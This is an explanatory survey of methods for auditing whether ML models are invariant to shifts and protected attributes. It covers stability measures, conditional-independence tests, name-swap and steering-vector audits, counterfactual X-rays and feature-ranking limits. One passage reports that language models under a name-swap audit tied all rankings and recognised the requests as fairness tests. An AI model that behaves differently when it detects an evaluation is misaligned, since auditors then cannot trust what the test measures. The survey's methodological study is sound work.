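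stability = min over new distributions Q of KL(Q, P), such that the average cost under Q is at least y

The argument for this approach is that people can usually say how much loss or error they would tolerate, but not how large a KL divergence from the data distribution to expect. Namkoong and colleagues compare the approach to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which convinced people partly because only an implausibly strong hidden factor could have explained it away.

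In another of their examples, average accuracy was a poor guide to performance in later years. Two models trained on 2015 data to predict whether people use healthcare were almost equally accurate on other data from that year, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. In the problems the researchers studied, the designs their measure rated most stable kept performing well under a range of shifts.

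*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls stability measures more intuitive than those that need the size of the shift in advance. That is true of their inputs, but the result can be hard to interpret. For the sepsis model, with the frequency of sepsis held fixed, the smallest change in test orders that raises the error to 6% has a KL divergence of 0.089, which is 0.91 on the s-value scale. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest, from experience, treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, so the model looks fragile.

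However, no sensible hospital would make the shift behind that number. Doctors would test 23% of patients without sepsis, up from 10%, but only 16% of those with it, down from 80%. The KL divergence is small because septic patients are so few that even a drastic change in how often doctors test them hardly alters the overall distribution. If doctors kept testing 80% of septic patients, they would have to test 27% of the others before the error reached 6%. An auditor should therefore report the shift itself as well as its size, so that doctors can judge whether it could happen.

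Stability against large losses can also take far more data to estimate. Namkoong and colleagues prove this for losses that are usually small but occasionally very large. If losses follow an exponential distribution and the threshold is up to twice the average loss, halving the estimation error takes about four times as much data, as is usual in statistics. If the threshold is four times the average, it takes about 16 times as much.

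All these measures change how common each kind of case is, but not the cases themselves. They therefore don't cover a shift such as a hospital's thermometers reading half a degree too high, which changes the data for the same patients. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) allows both kinds of change and measures the smallest combination that raises the error to a chosen rate. This requires a choice that the simpler measures don't, because someone has to decide how much altering a temperature counts relative to making a type of patient more common, and the result can depend on that decision.

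### Testing whether hospitals differ

An auditor with data from several hospitals can also test for invariance directly. The question is whether patients with the same features have the same chance of sepsis wherever they are treated:

P(sepsis | features, hospital) = P(sepsis | features)

Statisticians call this conditional independence of sepsis and hospital, given the features. Kühne and colleagues describe two ways to test it by training models:

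- **Does the environment help predict the target?** One classifier predicts sepsis from the features and the hospital. Another uses the same features but hospital labels that the auditor has shuffled among the patients. If the version with the true labels is significantly better at ranking septic patients above the others, the test rejects invariance.
- **Does the target help predict the environment?** One model predicts the hospital from the features and whether the patient has sepsis. The other uses shuffled sepsis labels. If the true labels lead to significantly better predictions, the test again rejects invariance.

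Suppose the only feature is the model's own score, and two hospitals each have 1,000 patients with a high score. Of these, 300 have sepsis at Hospital A and 200 at Hospital B. Knowing the hospital changes a patient's estimated risk from 25% to 30% at Hospital A or 20% at Hospital B. Knowing whether a patient has sepsis also helps predict the hospital, since 60% of the high-scoring patients with sepsis come from Hospital A, compared with 47% of those without it. Testing whether the hospital helps predict sepsis and testing whether sepsis helps predict the hospital both check for the same dependence, but they fit different models, so with limited data one test may detect it when the other does not.

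These tests check whether a score means the same thing everywhere, while the sepsis declaration limits errors, so a model can pass one check and fail the other.

### What a passed test leaves open

Reweighting cannot create cases that are missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that emergency department records cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department. In the sepsis example, the estimate for septic patients whom doctors did not test depends on only 40 people. If the hospital had tested every septic patient, the data would contain no information about the model's errors on untested septic patients.

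Anscombe's fourth dataset illustrates this danger. Ten of its eleven points have the same x-value, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. Most people would call that slope fragile, but its s-value is 0, the most stable result possible, because the eleventh point is higher than all the others and the slope stays positive however the points are weighted. A new point could greatly change the slope, but the s-value only accounts for reweighting the existing points.

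An invariance found by comparing hospitals may not hold at other hospitals. Invariant risk minimization has the same limit. Kühne and colleagues note that invariance across the training environments need not extend to new ones, even with unlimited data.

A test that finds no difference has not shown that there is none. Suppose each hospital had only 50 high-scoring patients and the true rates of sepsis were still 30% and 20%. A standard test would detect the difference only about one time in five. With 100,000 such patients at each hospital, the same test would almost always reject invariance for rates of 25% and 26%, a difference that may not matter to any doctor. It is better to test whether the data rule out a difference larger than the declared tolerance, because a small sample then makes it harder for the developer to pass, not easier.

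Small samples are an obstacle in medicine. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) evaluated ways to improve predictions for the patient groups for whom models do worst, and none consistently beat ordinary training on all the data. But the researchers report that their estimates were imprecise and that they may have had too little statistical power to detect differences, because some groups were small and the outcomes were rare.

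Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, for continuous data, no test of conditional independence can work without assumptions. If a test keeps its false alarm rate at or below 5% for every distribution that satisfies conditional independence, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any particular violation, so an auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

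The reason is roughly that no two patients have the same blood pressure if it is measured finely enough. The auditor can therefore compare only similar patients at two hospitals, and a sufficiently irregular relation between blood pressure and sepsis could explain any difference between them. Auditors have to assume that sepsis risk changes smoothly with blood pressure, or that their classifier can represent the true relation.

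These assumptions can fail. Suppose the risk of sepsis rises steeply after age 80, but the classifier can fit only a straight line, and Hospital A has many patients over 80. Knowing the hospital then improves the predictions because it partly stands in for age. The test rejects invariance even though patients of the same age have the same risk at both hospitals. Grouping patients into age bands simplifies the comparison, but the auditor then has to assume that patients within each band are alike.

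### When equal error is the wrong standard

Many audits calculate a model's error separately for each group and treat any gap as a fault. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually have such gaps if the groups differ in their features or in how common the outcome is.

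Suppose a model gives each patient a risk of either 10% or 60%, and that risk is correct for every patient. It gives a warning at 60%. Each group has 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 10% risk | 900 | 500 |
| Patients at 60% risk | 100 | 500 |
| Misclassified | 13% | 25% |
| Share of cases missed | 60% | 14% |

A score means the same in both groups, but Group B's error rate is almost twice Group A's, while Group A has a far larger share of missed cases. Each group could therefore claim that the model treats it worse. Without more information for the model, nobody can reduce the error for Group B, and the only way to equalize the error rates is to make worse predictions for Group A.

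Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a comparison that accounts for such differences. The auditor reweights the whole population to match one group in some respect, such as its risk scores, and compares the result with the model's performance in that group. If the whole population above were reweighted to match Group B's scores, half the patients would be at each risk level and the error would be 25%, the same as in Group B, so the difference in scores explains the gap.

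The right variable to match on depends on how the groups differ. If they differ only in their features, and the features predict the outcome the same way in every group, matching on features removes the gap. If they differ only in how common the disease is, matching on who has the disease removes it, provided the model doesn't use group membership. In American census data, differences in features explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for models predicting income than for models predicting enrolment in public health insurance. For insurance, adding group membership as an input also improved predictions for nearly every group.

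A gap between groups can be unacceptable even when differences in their features explain it. Matching on features can also hide a bad model. If a model ignores group membership and predicts badly for everyone with certain features, it will show no gap between groups among people who share those features. The method also treats recorded outcomes as correct, but hospitals can miss sepsis in patients they do not test, and arrest records leave out crimes that the police missed. Pfohl and colleagues warn that auditors can trust neither kind of evaluation with unrepresentative data unless they make explicit assumptions about how the bias arose.

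The same problem affects a single error ceiling for every subpopulation, like the one in the sepsis declaration. The group with the most errors may be patients who are hard for anyone to diagnose. A developer could instead promise that the model will do at least as well as current practice on the same patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared their sepsis model with qSOFA, a simple warning score that hospitals already use, on the patients for whom the model did worst. The model was significantly more accurate at every group size. But because sepsis is rare, a hospital choosing between the two should also compare how many cases each misses.

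## Checking a declared invariance by changing inputs and inspecting the model

An auditor can change one detail about an applicant and run the model again to see whether it treats the same applicant differently, which comparing populations does not show. The test doesn't require correct answers, so it works even when nobody knows which rejected applicants would have repaid a loan. However, it is difficult to change that detail without changing anything else.

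### Swapped names

Auditors of language models have borrowed the method of the résumé experiments with randomly assigned names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used 12 fictional profiles for each of hiring, lending and emergency medicine, and paired every profile with 40 names chosen to signal race and gender. Five current models rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four, across 40,726 requests.

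After correction for the number of tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. To check that the audit could detect bias, the researchers planted artificial gaps in the rankings. The analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, about as much as any name changed the ranking.

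The most obvious test, ranking four applications that differed only in the name, was uninformative. The models always ranked them as ties, but they also always tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and when asked the purpose of such requests, they usually described them as fairness tests. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also varied the quality of the applications and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and list position. Only 2% of the models' unprompted answers then described the request as a fairness test.

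Random variation in a model's answers can also look like bias. Suppose a model's scores for one unchanged profile vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, two runs then differ by 2.3 points, while the highest and lowest of six runs differ by 5.1. An auditor who compares the spread across six names with the difference between two repeat runs will therefore find a ratio of about 2.25, even if the model ignores names. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *AgentFairBench*. In an earlier draft, they had mistaken a ratio of 2.4 for substantial bias. In their corrected analysis, they found only a small effect in hiring, with white men's names scoring lowest.

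The auditor also has to decide what counts as a change. If a swap turns 10 rejections into acceptances and 10 acceptances into rejections among 100 people, the acceptance rate stays the same but 20 people get a different decision. Morla and colleagues report both the share of decisions that flip and the difference in scores.

### What else a name changes

Replacing the name Emily with Lakisha changes an applicant's apparent race, but names also signal social class and differ in familiarity. Morla and colleagues accept that no audit based on names can fully separate these differences from race.

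Swapping a name can also change how a language model divides the text, because these models break uncommon words into pieces. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), 44 of the 60 names split into more than one piece. The paper therefore compares name swaps with other edits, such as replacing Emily with the invented word "Zephyrox", or Harvard with Stanford. If "Zephyrox" changes the output as much as Lakisha does, the auditor has little reason to attribute the change to race. These comparisons are imperfect too, because universities have social associations and an invented word may not look like a name.

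Other ways of signalling race can lead to different conclusions. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race by a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and measured how each signal changed the answers. The changes for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same, but changes for users of the same race correlated at only about 0.66 across different kinds of signal. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some signals and disfavour them with others.

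A declaration that a model is "invariant to race" is therefore too vague to test. It has to specify which signals of race must not change the model's answers, such as particular names or dialects.

### Generated counterfactual X-rays

A chest X-ray has no name to swap, but neural networks can often tell a patient's self-reported race from one, which doctors cannot do. A diagnostic model could therefore use race without anyone having recorded it. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, test for this by generating altered scans:

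1. They train an image generator on X-rays labelled with the patients' self-reported race.
2. The system compresses each test X-ray into a numerical code and adjusts the code to remove information about race.
3. From that code, the generator produces a version of the scan for each racial label.
4. The diagnostic model assesses every version, and a statistical test checks whether its predictions depend on the label.

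The researchers used two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, from patients who identified as Asian, Black or white. For each collection, they trained 100 models to detect five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They calculated the share of cases in which each model's prediction stayed the same whatever the racial label. When this share was below 80%, the test indicated bias 96.3% of the time on CheXpert and 95.7% on MIMIC-CXR. When it was higher, the figures were 15.3% and 14.7%. Ordinary comparisons of prediction rates between groups often missed models that were clearly biased.

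Ma and colleagues describe the reports of about 15% as false alarms, but some of these models may still have changed up to a fifth of their predictions when race changed. Their test checks for any dependence at all, so an auditor who wants to allow a small amount would have to modify it.

The results on real scans also depend partly on the generator being right. Nobody knows how a patient's X-ray would have looked if the patient were of another race, so the researchers used the same generator's codes to decide which models were biased. On simulated data, where they knew the truth, the detection rate was 96.1% and the false alarm rate was 22.0%.

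Checks on the generator were encouraging. One network could distinguish real scans of Black and white patients almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.56 when the researchers converted one group's scans to match the other's and tested it on these alongside the other group's real scans. Another network, trained to spot generated images, also did little better than chance.

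These checks do not show that the conversion preserved the signs of disease. Suppose an enlarged heart appears in 30% of one racial group's scans and 20% of another's. A code that records heart size exactly also carries some information about race, so removing all information about race also removes some information about heart size. The generator may then change the apparent diagnosis along with the race, and a fair model would respond to the changed diagnosis. Ma and colleagues recommend having radiologists inspect the altered images.

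### Responsiveness verification

For tabular data, an auditor can write down the permitted changes directly. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that only requires submitting inputs and seeing outputs. The auditor specifies which features may change, which rules connect them and what side effects a change has, such as that a social media account that posts more often will probably also post more links. Software then draws random inputs that obey these rules and counts how often the prediction changes.

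Suppose a lender declares that its decisions do not depend on an applicant's email provider, type of phone or time of application. Let τ be the highest acceptable share of such changes that alter the decision. If the true share is τ or more, the chance that n random changes all leave the decision alone is at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. To keep the chance of wrongly passing the model at or below α, the auditor needs:

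(1 − τ)ⁿ ≤ α, or n ≥ log α / log(1 − τ)

With τ = 10% and α = 5%, this gives 28.4, so 29 samples are enough if the decision never changes. The table shows how many samples the auditor needs for other limits at the same α, and how many if one sample changes the decision.

| Limit on the share of changes that alter the decision | Samples needed if none does | Samples needed if one does |
|---|---|---|
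| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Each result applies only to one applicant and to changes drawn at random, so it offers little protection against someone who searches for a change that alters the decision. If 1% of changes alter it, a person who can try 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The rules must also describe the possible changes accurately. Cheon and colleagues looked for a model that could detect automated Twitter accounts and was hard to fool. When they simplified the rules to make the calculation easier, the chosen model seemed impossible to fool, but under the exact rules an account could change 57.1% of the model's predictions. Choosing a model under the exact rules reduced this to 9.9%, with a small loss of accuracy. Where experts disagree about the rules, they suggest repeating the test under each version to see whether the conclusion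 holds.

The method can also find models that respond too little. The researchers trained a model on records of 29,400 people from New York State to predict who would be arrested within three years of release. They then let each person's past arrests fall to zero and participation in rehabilitation programmes rise, while keeping age and sentence fixed. For 17.3% of the people predicted to be rearrested, almost none of these changes could alter the prediction. The main reasons were age at release and a record of drug abuse. A judge who assumes that the score reflects criminal history would be wrong about these people.

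### Changing a concept inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's internals can try to change the concept of gender without choosing a particular name. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) do this in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* by altering a language model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an output.

They first compare the activations for texts that the model associates more with women or more with men. The difference gives a direction v, called a steering vector. For each loan application, they remove any explicit mention of gender, take out whatever part of the activations h lies along v, and add a chosen amount back:

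h′ = h − (part of h along v) + λv

Changing λ from −1 to 1 moves the activations from masculine to feminine. The slope of the model's output against λ is its sensitivity to gender, which should be close to zero if the model is invariant.

The table compares the results with two input tests on the same task. Numbers are in percentage points, and a negative number means the model was less likely to rate women as bad credit risks.

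| Model | Stating the applicant's gender | Using strongly male or female names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

For Llama 3.1, stating the gender had almost no effect, but steering had a clear one. When the researchers then added names given almost exclusively to one sex, these also had a large effect. This is good evidence that the dependence was real, and it shows that better inputs could have exposed it without access to the model's internals. An auditor could therefore use steering to find where more input tests are worthwhile.

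Steering also seemed to leave other concepts mostly unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, it changed the contributions of features such as credit history to the variation in the output by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

Another task shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Saul-7B, a model for legal texts, had to decide whether to convict a defendant from one sentence the defendant had spoken. Switching the sentence from White Mainstream English to African American English raised the conviction rate by 2.9 points. Steering towards the concept "Black" gave a sensitivity of 19.7 points with one vector and 4.6 points with a vector from different texts. Stating the defendant's race explicitly lowered the conviction rate for Black defendants by 14.7 points.

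### What could make a steering result misleading

Part of the gap between 2.9 and 19.7 may come from how λ is scaled. The researchers set the size of one unit using other texts, so one unit may not match the difference between two real defendants.

A steering vector may also contain more than the intended concept. The vector that produced the 19.7 result was built from texts in African American English and their standard English counterparts, including some tweets, so it may partly represent informal language. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that steering shows a way to control a model but does not prove that the model itself uses the concept.

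Adding any of many vectors to a model's activations can have the same effect on its output. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two activations. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect as adding (1, 5), so we cannot tell from the output which vector represents gender. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this for small changes. In one of their experiments, two vectors for positive sentiment pointed in partly opposite directions but changed the tone of a model's answers about equally.

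*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that steering pushes activations to values no real input would produce. The model's response to such values may reveal little about how it treats real applicants. An auditor should therefore try several vectors from different texts and confirm any large effect with ordinary inputs.

Looking for a concept inside a model without changing that concept provides even weaker evidence. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) found that activations in the language model Mistral-7B reflected real differences of opinion between American demographic groups, but replacing the whole identity in a prompt moved the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their error. Finding information about race inside a model therefore does not show that its decisions depend on race.

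### The limits of feature rankings

Many auditors use simpler evidence, a ranking of features by their importance to a model's predictions. The most common method, SHAP, divides the credit for each prediction among the features. If race or a suspected proxy ranks near the bottom, the auditor may conclude that the model hardly uses it.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

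- **Faithful:** it matches how much the model actually relies on each feature.
- **Stable:** it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- **Complete:** it places one feature above the other in every pair.

The proof is short. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income are so closely related that a credit model can do equally well by relying mainly on either. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces one that relies more on the debt ratio. A faithful and complete ranking puts income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other, so it cannot be stable across training runs. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

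Here the underspecification described earlier affects the explanation instead of the prediction. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable feature rankings. When two features are interchangeable, their order can reverse in half of all retraining runs, so a lender might tell a rejected applicant that income was the main reason when another run would have ranked debt first.

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to give up completeness by averaging the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the data do not separate two features. The averages describe which features models of that kind tend to use, but an applicant receives a decision from one particular model. The proof concerns rankings that must stay the same after retraining, so it does not rule out an auditor faithfully ranking the features of that one model.

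Even a ranking that accurately reflects how much a model relies on each input is poor evidence of invariance. If a model relies entirely on the debt ratio, income will rank last, but people with low incomes may still get worse scores because their debt ratios are higher. To find out whether a change in income would alter a decision, an auditor should change the income and everything that would change with it, then run the model.

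### A model that ignored its input

A model can pass an invariance test by ignoring information it needs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discover, Falsify, Revise*, found an extreme case while auditing models that AI agents had written to predict how cells respond to chemical compounds. Each model received measurements of untreated cells, a description of the compound and the dose.

One high-scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.3153 with the measured responses. A model given only the untreated cells scored 0.3142. When the auditors replaced each compound with another, the high-scoring model's predictions did not change.

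The source code showed why. The compound was supposed to influence the prediction through attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to stored items:

weight of an item = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all items

The agent had supplied only one item. Its weight was therefore always 1, whatever score the compound gave it.

The audit method CellAudit checks separately whether an input can reach the output, whether predictions depend on it, and whether that dependence makes them more accurate. In a sample of 48 models, 47 changed their predictions when the compound changed, but only 20 predicted clearly better with the correct compound in both test sets. A change in output alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful from an input.

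When the researchers included these checks in the search for new models, they found models that did benefit from knowing the compound and scored slightly higher, at 0.3173. But the benefit can be specific to one dataset. After they retrained a group of fixed designs on independently collected data, knowing the dose still helped, but the evidence that knowing the compound helped did not hold up.

An auditor can guard against excessive invariance by also requiring the output to change when certain inputs change. Cyberey and colleagues' framework allows for this. For example, it can require a university's model to become more likely to admit an applicant as the applicant's qualifications improve. An invariance declaration could also list changes that must affect the prediction.

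### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays uncertain | Who usually grants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether specified changes move the output, and how often | Effects of changes nobody tried, and behaviour outside the audit | The developer or operator, unless the product is public |
| Outputs and relevant data | Error rates, and whether using an input improves predictions | Cases missing from the data, and why the model depends on an input | The hospital, university or company that holds the data |
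| Weights and source code | Whether an input can reach the output, and how changes to activations affect it | Whether an internal direction represents the intended concept | The developer, by publishing them or by private agreement |

An auditor needs data, however much access they have to the model. An auditor with a diagnostic model's weights but no patient records cannot measure how often it is wrong. The X-ray test needs access only to the diagnostic model's outputs, but training the test's generator takes a large collection of scans. Stanford releases CheXpert under a research agreement, and MIMIC-CXR requires a licence for credentialed users. Whoever holds the records can therefore decide who can audit a model that someone else built.

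Averaging feature rankings requires still more access, because the auditor has to retrain the model many times. The auditor usually has to get the training data and code from the developer, or ask the developer to do the retraining.

Cyberey and colleagues could examine their models without special permission because the developers had published the weights. An outside auditor of a closed commercial model has to negotiate access with the developer. The developer has reason to withhold the weights, which are valuable and easy to copy, but it could let the auditor run tests on the developer's computers. A regulator that can keep a product off the market is in a stronger position to demand this than a journalist or a rejected applicant.

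An auditor who sees only outputs also has to repeat the tests regularly, because the developer can replace the model without announcing it.
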